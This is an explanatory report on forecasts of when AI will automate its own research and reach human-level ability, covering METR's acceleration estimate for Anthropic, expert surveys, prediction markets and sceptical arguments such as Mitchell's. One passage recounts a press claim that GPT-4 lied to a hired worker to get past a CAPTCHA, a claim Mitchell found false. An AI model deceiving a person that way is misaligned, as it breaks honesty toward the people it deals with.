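The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores of unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, headcounts, internal surveys and the company's own analyses, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

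METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based the estimate largely on a comparison of how fast scores on AECI rose before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

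| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last two rows, from Bot Mutiny, are reasons for caution. A figure of 1.1 means there is hardly any acceleration. METR offered two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores understated how good the older models were, some of the apparent speed-up could come from a baseline that was too low.

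The estimate also depends on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, an earlier release, gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looks only at released models could reasonably see one large jump with Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress.

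In a separate estimate, METR's team guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but they thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told them that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would change soon.

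Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Engineers who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

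METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its staff said they were not confident in this conclusion, and they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information came in. They also gave reasons why the overall pace might be slower or faster than they thought. AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is. But some growth rates had risen further very recently, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

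#### Whether outsiders can trust the figures

Until this investigation, nearly all the evidence on AI in AI research came from the companies that sell the models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic later reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. This statistic has a similar weakness, since Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

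METR's investigation partly addresses this objection, because its staff saw the underlying data and reached their own conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the removal and added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still unsure which was right. As a result, readers can't check most of METR's reasons for thinking the pace has doubled.

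Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also suit a company that preferred not to be checked.

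Anthropic's public report in August 2026 understated how much AI was speeding up its research, although AI companies are often suspected of exaggerating how powerful their products are. The company wrote that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by the Associated Press in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section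 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Doubling the pace does not by itself cause an explosion. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to cause one.

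A rough calculation shows what his objection turns on. Suppose AI makes researchers $u$ times as productive and the overall pace of progress rises as $u^a$, where $a$ is below 1 because research also needs experiments and computing power. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the employees' figure of 12 were accurate, then

$$12^a = 1.7, \quad \text{so } a \approx 0.21$$

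To double the pace again, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by about another 26 ($2^{1/a}$, using the unrounded value of $a \approx 0.21$). If the employees exaggerated and the true factor is 4, then $a$ is about 0.38 and the further gain needed is only about sixfold. Given METR's estimate of the overall pace, a smaller real gain in staff productivity implies stronger feedback.

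Self-reported productivity had doubled in a few months because employees were using Claude Mythos 5. If it kept doubling every four months, the sixfold gain would take about ten months and the 26-fold gain about nineteen. So the pace could double again by 2028 even with the weaker feedback. But this estimate extrapolates from the survey answers that METR trusts least, and it assumes that $a$ stays constant even as easy ideas run out and experiments get more expensive. Those limits are partly why Ege Erdil, for example, expects a much later date.

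METR's staff had also thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research normally yields diminishing returns and progress had depended heavily on growth in computing power. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. To the extent that the result is right, it is evidence against Naam, because it surprised well-informed people who had shared some of his doubts.

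### From a doubled pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's estimate into a date. One concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. They consider this skill the main thing human researchers still contribute.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
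| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in productivity gains per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

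Several of the six methods depend on the same data from one company, Anthropic, so their similar answers are weaker support than six independent results would be. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

The February 2027 figure deserves particular suspicion because it comes from a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed an important test. The full model produces many possible histories, each with different assumptions, and the group kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the histories had reached that speed. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. The group says that its search for what went wrong is highly preliminary and that the modelling may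 contain errors because it was published quickly, but thinks it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

Much depends on where the true pace falls within METR's range. AI accounts for about 80% of the increase over the old rate, so if the total pace is twice the old rate, AI's factor is about 1.8, close to the group's 1.7. If the total pace is 1.3 times the old rate, which would not surprise METR, AI's factor is about 1.24. That is within the range Greenblatt had expected and would give forecasters little reason to move their dates by years. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he names METR's estimate as the reason. Kokotajlo had less far to move. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, then raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 after a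 preliminary look at newer data. By contrast, the estimate from METR's report puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario.

A deliberate slowdown would also push the dates back. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for one in September 2026, while METR's staff were still examining his company's data. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but US President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not.

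The group's 2027 date for SAR assumes no substantial slowdown, so a slowdown would not prove the date wrong, but a forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. A forecaster with these estimates would consider SAR in 2027 likely without a slowdown but slightly unlikely overall.

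## The case for decades

Many AI researchers and professional forecasters put the median year for human-level AI in the 2030s, the 2040s or later. Most give an early date some probability but spread the rest over a much longer period than Kokotajlo or Bengio does, either because they think the missing abilities will be hard to build or because they are forecasting a more demanding milestone.

### The AI Impacts surveys

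AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys asking AI researchers when advanced AI might arrive. It ran the first with academic partners in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2016 survey drew replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The main question concerns **high-level machine intelligence (HLMI)**, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than human-level AI as usually understood, since "every task" includes physical work such as surgery and roofing. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical, so the results can be compared across surveys.

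Each respondent gives either probabilities for three set dates or dates for three set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to estimate a probability for every year, then average the curves. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains for the first survey.

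An invented survey with three respondents shows what averaging does.

| HLMI exists by | Respondent A | Respondent B | Respondent C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 9% |
| 2040 | 60% | 25% | 2% | 29% |
| 2050 | 80% | 50% | 4% | 45% |
| 2075 | 95% | 80% | 10% | 62% |
| 2100 | 99% | 90% | 15% | 68% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2058, eight years after B's median, because C's doubts lower it. In the early years the average depends mostly on A, who contributes nearly seven of the nine percentage points for 2030. Similarly, the 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may come mostly from a minority of respondents who thought it quite likely, even if most thought it had almost no chance.

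In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski examined how much these choices affect the forecast dates. More flexible curves hardly change them. Taking the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean changes them a lot, but he had very low confidence that the median is better. He was much more confident that the published results should show how widely individual answers vary, which a single averaged curve hides.

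| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Every occupation automatable, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. The most recent dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Accounts of the older surveys differ slightly, and Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

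AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, 21 months later. The respondents answered before METR published its first time-horizon measurements. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. As Portfolio reports, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Including more of them would probably have moved the date earlier. How replies from the 90% who didn't respond would have changed the date is harder to guess.

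Surveys like this give early arrival a higher chance than their medians suggest. The 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a log-normal curve through those two points gives about 27% by late 2033 and 45% by late 2043. Bengio's 90% range for human-level AI implied 50% and 95% at roughly the same dates. He therefore gave about twice the average respondent's chance of arrival within ten years, but one-eleventh the chance of a wait longer than twenty years (5% against 55%). Part of that difference comes from the stricter definition of HLMI.

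### The 69-year gap

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents on average dated it 69 years later than HLMI. But jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than HLMI.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) had already noted this problem in the 2016 survey, where the automation question was worded to be logically equivalent to the HLMI question but produced a much later date. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about both tasks and occupations. Log-normal curves through the published points give a 50% chance that machines could do all human work by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and about an 18% chance when it was about occupations.

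Nobody knows exactly why. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey find the size of the gap unclear and think that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of the job they find hardest to imagine a machine doing, such as a priest or a heart surgeon, and estimate when that job will be automated.

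Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They suggest that full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines, which would easily account for some decades. But AI Impacts asked when machines *could* do the work, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have included adoption time anyway.

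The RAND report also misstates the HLMI question. It gives the definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used the same abbreviation for a much easier target: machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (Large language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the four human authors directed and checked it.) According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the median answer of the 170 people Müller and Bostrom surveyed was 2040, about twenty years earlier than in AI Impacts' first survey. Other researchers asked about superintelligence and offered only broad bands of years. In Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of this kind, 67.5% of respondents chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never".

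Sarma and colleagues note that even with the definition fixed, the form of the question can move the date by 10 to 15 years. People asked for the probability that such AI will arrive by a given year tend to imply later dates than people asked for the year by which its arrival reaches a given probability.

If the two questions mean the same thing, the analysts could combine the answers. Adamczewski thought this would greatly change the main result and was moderately confident that it would improve it. Using the same responses but giving equal weight to the two log-normal curves for 2023 puts the combined median at around 2070, 23 years later than the date usually quoted from the survey.

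A separate 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers gives another reason for caution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the newly contacted researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, but people who had already taken part in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. Yet the date by which respondents thought AI would probably write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Respondents brought a difficult milestone 25 years closer without bringing HLMI closer, which suggests that many don't work out the HLMI date from the steps that lead to it.

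These forecast dates are therefore very uncertain, perhaps by several decades. Their direction of change is more trustworthy, because both have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 years for HLMI and 66 years for full automation.

### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Deployment may not explain the gap in the survey, but it does explain many other disagreements about dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

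- **Capability:** an AI system with the ability in question exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** businesses and the public use that ability in widely available products.
- **Social transformation:** AI measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 may therefore agree completely about what will happen. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people who share a definition often reach very different conclusions, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data.

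### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reports what they thought in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

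- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year under the same condition was 2047.

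Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The median year moves to about 2057. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median answer to each question separately. News reports that give 2050 as the year the experts expect AGI have the date about seven years too early.

The definition is more demanding than it first appears. A single profession, say psychotherapy, could delay AGI for decades even if AI had overtaken people in all the others. An AI company could also have the system in its laboratory for a year before selling it. But the panel's forecasts for nearer events seem too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. During the survey, METR measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours for an early version of Claude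 Mythos Preview, and eight hours is only 1.4 doublings beyond that. The horizon would reach eight hours in late 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2027 if it doubled every seven. This is one reason to give the panel's AGI dates somewhat less weight. Another is that experts underestimated recent progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

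Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many volunteers, gives much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that its median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". Metaculus has to be able to settle its questions, so they use specific tests that somebody can check. A machine could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do many jobs, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Metaculus forecasters have a good record on short-range questions but, like everyone else, have no record on a question like this one.

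A small online poll in October 2026 shows how loosely people use the term AGI. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to tell us much about researchers in general. Still, people who look at the same chatbots and disagree about whether AGI has already arrived probably disagree about what the term means.

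#### Alexander's distribution

Unusually, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a whole set of probabilities and says what each one refers to. He published them in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
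| Time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| Time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

Alexander expects AI to surpass the best human minds before most offices have finished adopting AI of ordinary human ability. A forecaster who watched only employment figures could therefore notice superhuman AI several years after it arrives.

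In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, three years before his median. He places a quarter of his probability after 2045 to allow for the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Late dates like these make his median later without changing the most likely year.

Alexander also said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved his dates earlier, so if Alexander still defers to him, the June numbers are probably out of date.

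#### Erdil's 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November. Erdil is not sceptical about automation in general, and he co-founded a company to help bring it about, as thezvi describes in *You Better Mechanize*.

His dates have also moved earlier. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he defended an estimate of about 30 years, or around 2055, for AI to be able to do "literally everything" that people do remotely. If full automation in his newer forecast covers at least all remote work, his median has moved about 15 years earlier in less than two years.

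Erdil still gives perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI will accelerate its own development and produce extreme superintelligence within the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Their probabilities for that period differ only by a factor of about three to five, even though Erdil's median is thirteen years after Kokotajlo's expected date. Erdil's median of 2040 seems to combine two quite different futures, one in which AI improves itself explosively within a few years and a likelier one in which full automation takes until the 2040s or beyond.

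#### What each forecast requires

| Forecast | Physical work included? | Must the AI be on sale? | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI (December 2024) | Yes, every task | No | 2042 |
| FRI experts (spring 2026) | No | Yes, at limited cost | 2050 if before 2100, otherwise about 2057 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | A test of robotics | No | October 2032 |
| Alexander (June 2026) | No | No | 2034 |
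| Erdil (November 2026) | Probably | Unclear | 2040 |

Different definitions explain some of the differences. Alexander's AGI needs to do only 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so it should come before FRI's, which has to beat strong professionals in all of them. But definitions can't explain why AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical ones, when FRI's experts later gave 2050 for a system that needs no body. The requirement that FRI's system be on sale at a limited price might add a few years. The rest of the gap probably reflects either a real disagreement between the two groups or many of AI Impacts' respondents not taking "every task" literally.

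### Adoption takes time

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan defended this view against the prediction of a fast intelligence explosion when he debated Kokotajlo in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025).

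Electric motors did little for American factories at first. Many owners replaced the steam engine that drove all their machines with one large motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt the factories so that each machine had its own motor, and retrained workers for the new layout. Industry-wide productivity rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite.

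A hospital that buys an AI able to diagnose patients faces a similar delay. It has to connect the system to its records, settle who is liable for mistakes, satisfy regulators and change how its doctors work. A better model shortens some of this work, but it can't shorten the wait if a regulator requires two years of evidence about patients.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the comparison with electricity may fail because a company can send new software to every customer in a day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Alexander adds that firms adopting computers had to hire technicians and buy specialist programs, whereas AGI could connect itself to a firm's systems and train the staff. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs where they were invaluable, and he halves that to about 10 years for AI because it has spread faster so far. He considers regulation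 the best reason to expect a longer delay, but notes that it has held up Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

These replies suggest that a delay of four decades is too long for office work. They are less convincing for medicine or transport, where mistakes can kill people. ChatGPT's 100 million users are also weaker evidence than they seem, because trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one.

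Slow adoption mainly delays deployment and social transformation. It gives little reason to expect the capability itself to arrive late, and Kokotajlo's forecast is about capability. His intelligence explosion requires one AI company to use its own models for its research, and Anthropic already does. Supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that machines learn many abilities only through use, as driverless cars improved by driving on real roads, so slow adoption would hold back capability too. This seems right for nursing or negotiation, but it doesn't clearly apply to writing code, where a computer can check the result in seconds.

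### Physical work

Full automation also requires robots that can do physical work, and building them takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manufacturers build enough robots to replace 100,000 workers in the first year and double their output every year after that. They would need about 13 years to build enough for a billion jobs. If they could replace 10 million workers in the first year, they would still need nearly seven. Starting with a hundred times as many robots only roughly halves the time, because the growth rate matters more. Superhuman AI could speed up that growth by designing better factories, but mines, power stations and chip plants would still take time to build.

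The number of robots matters for deployment, but HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, requires only that suitable machines could do the work. Physical work delays HLMI only if robots with human dexterity are hard to invent, and it does not delay purely intellectual superhuman AI. A forecaster who counts physical work can therefore expect superhuman intellectual ability in 2030 and full automation in 2045 without contradiction.

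### Data, computing power and the feedback loop

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about what he calls a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion in which AI companies have a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better software alone would have to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the cycle of AI improving AI would go on for that long.

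Erdil expects automated researchers to face practical obstacles. They would have to share the same computers for large experiments, and they could run out of useful data. The internet has plenty of text but far fewer complete records of how someone ran a successful project for a year, including the decisions people don't usually write down. In an earlier debate with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil estimated that AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett estimated 10 to 15. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagreed mainly about whether agency, the ability to pursue goals over long periods, is a much harder problem than the specialised skills AI had already acquired.

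Alexander, who predicts earlier dates, accepts several of the same worries. Improvement may be harder for AI at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. AI may also need a better memory than the written notes current systems rely on, and a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow research more than he expects.

Kokotajlo replied that weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data would mostly disappear once AI had fully automated AI research. This argument holds only if AI can automate the research while it still has those weaknesses. An AI that learns slowly from experience may lack the research taste that people still supply. His reply is more plausible if AI can make up for poor judgement by running many small, quick tests than if the important tests each take weeks on thousands of chips.

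Recent evidence somewhat favours Kokotajlo, including METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faces no near-term bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Erdil can accept all of this and still expect the cycle to fizzle out, because a trend towards longer tasks does not show how much each completed task improves the next model.

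Some of his predictions are easier to check. By 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Many of those games reward long plans in unfamiliar surroundings, so success at them would weaken the case that agency is decades away. Failure would suggest that even his median date of 2040 is too early.

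## Mitchell's case that human-level AI is far off

Erdil expects a long wait because AI companies may run short of data and computing power. Melanie Mitchell has a more basic doubt, that researchers understand intelligence too poorly to know what they still have to build. She thinks this poor understanding has repeatedly made human-level AI look closer than it was.

### What she has said about the date

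Mitchell was clearest about timing in a New York Times essay, reprinted as *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), where she wrote that generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever creates it, will take "many decades, if not centuries". If "many" means at least three, it would arrive in 2049 or later.

In February 2021 Mitchell debated Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, in the Munk Debates podcast episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. According to the Computing Community Consortium, she said that we are "far from reaching that stage" and that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than expected. She was no more specific before the Toronto debate in 2023.

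By 2026 Mitchell was not giving even a rough number. In March she told the education writer Benjamin Riley that people in the field disagreed very much about the likely timelines (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). In her June essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, she neither repeated nor withdrew her 2019 estimate, and wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had got much better at predicting AI's future.

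Mitchell also sets a higher bar for human-level AI than most forecasters set for AGI. In the 2019 essay, she described human intelligence as a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a strong sense of self, and she doubted that anyone could build general intelligence without them. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the podcast, describes how this affected her argument with Russell. Mitchell said that a machine that burned all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense, so calling it superhuman would be a mistake. In the commentator's reading, Russell used "intelligence" to mean the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals.

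A machine could therefore be intelligent in Russell's sense decades before it was intelligent in Mitchell's. An AI that automated AI research but had no common sense about people would fulfil Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 without contradicting Mitchell's.

### The four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell asks why AI researchers have so often been overconfident. The field has swung between "AI springs", when new results bring funding and bold predictions, and "AI winters", when progress stalls and funding dries up. She attributes this overconfidence to four common assumptions, which she calls fallacies.

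#### Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence

When a machine does something impressive, people tend to assume that the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. They said this about the chess computer Deep Blue, then IBM's Watson, then OpenAI's GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

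The comparison suits Deep Blue, which could only play chess, better than it suits language models. GPT-3 could attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples, and later models can each write code, translate and answer medical questions. Such models are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, though that does not prove that they lead to human-level AI.

#### Easy things are easy and hard things are hard

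Tasks that people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement, have mostly been harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition. Because people are unaware of how much work their brains do when they see, walk or talk, they underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that does the same. Mitchell borrows an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus. When she wrote, AI had already mastered Go but was far from being able to play charades, which takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

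This is a good argument for a late date if human-level AI has to do everything people do, but it may support an earlier date for AI that can do AI research. Programming and mathematics may be easier for machines than charades, as chess and Go turned out to be. Mitchell lists complex mathematical problems among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines. AI might then greatly accelerate AI research before it could reliably clear a table, which is roughly what Kokotajlo expects.

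#### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then fooled themselves into thinking the program understood something. He suggested naming the part G0034 instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell thinks the term "machine learning" is misleading in the same way, because a person who has learned something can usually apply it in a new setting and a machine often can't.

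She makes the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare AI systems. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on benchmarks named after reading comprehension and language understanding, and news outlets claimed that computers read better than people. But these benchmarks covered only a small part of each skill, and machines could often find the right answer from statistical patterns in the questions.

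The temptation is stronger with chatbots because, as Mitchell told The Hub, people can hardly help projecting a mind onto anything that uses human language. Her example was a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in. She made similar objections to columns by Thomas Friedman in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. He had written of AI "teaching itself" new languages, which she said the training data could explain.

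These are good reasons to distrust an impression formed by chatting with a machine. They apply much less to a working program or a formal proof, because another computer can check those without relying on anyone's impression of the machine that produced them.

#### Intelligence is all in the brain

Some researchers estimate how much computing the brain does and expect human-level AI some time after hardware matches it. Mitchell cites a report whose author thought $10^{15}$ operations per second were more likely than not enough, given the right software. She objects that this approach treats the body as irrelevant. Neuroscientists have found close links between the brain systems for thinking and those for sensing and moving, and people seem to understand many abstract ideas through physical ones. She also suspects that emotions and "irrational" biases help make general intelligence possible,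 so a machine might not be able to have it without these limitations.

In the 2019 essay, she supported this by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered that perhaps it would not, because a person's neurons do fancy calculations but nobody can directly use them to add up a grocery bill. He may have been half right, since language models can be unreliable at long sums. But a model that can run a calculator program can still add fast, so the limitation need not hold it back.

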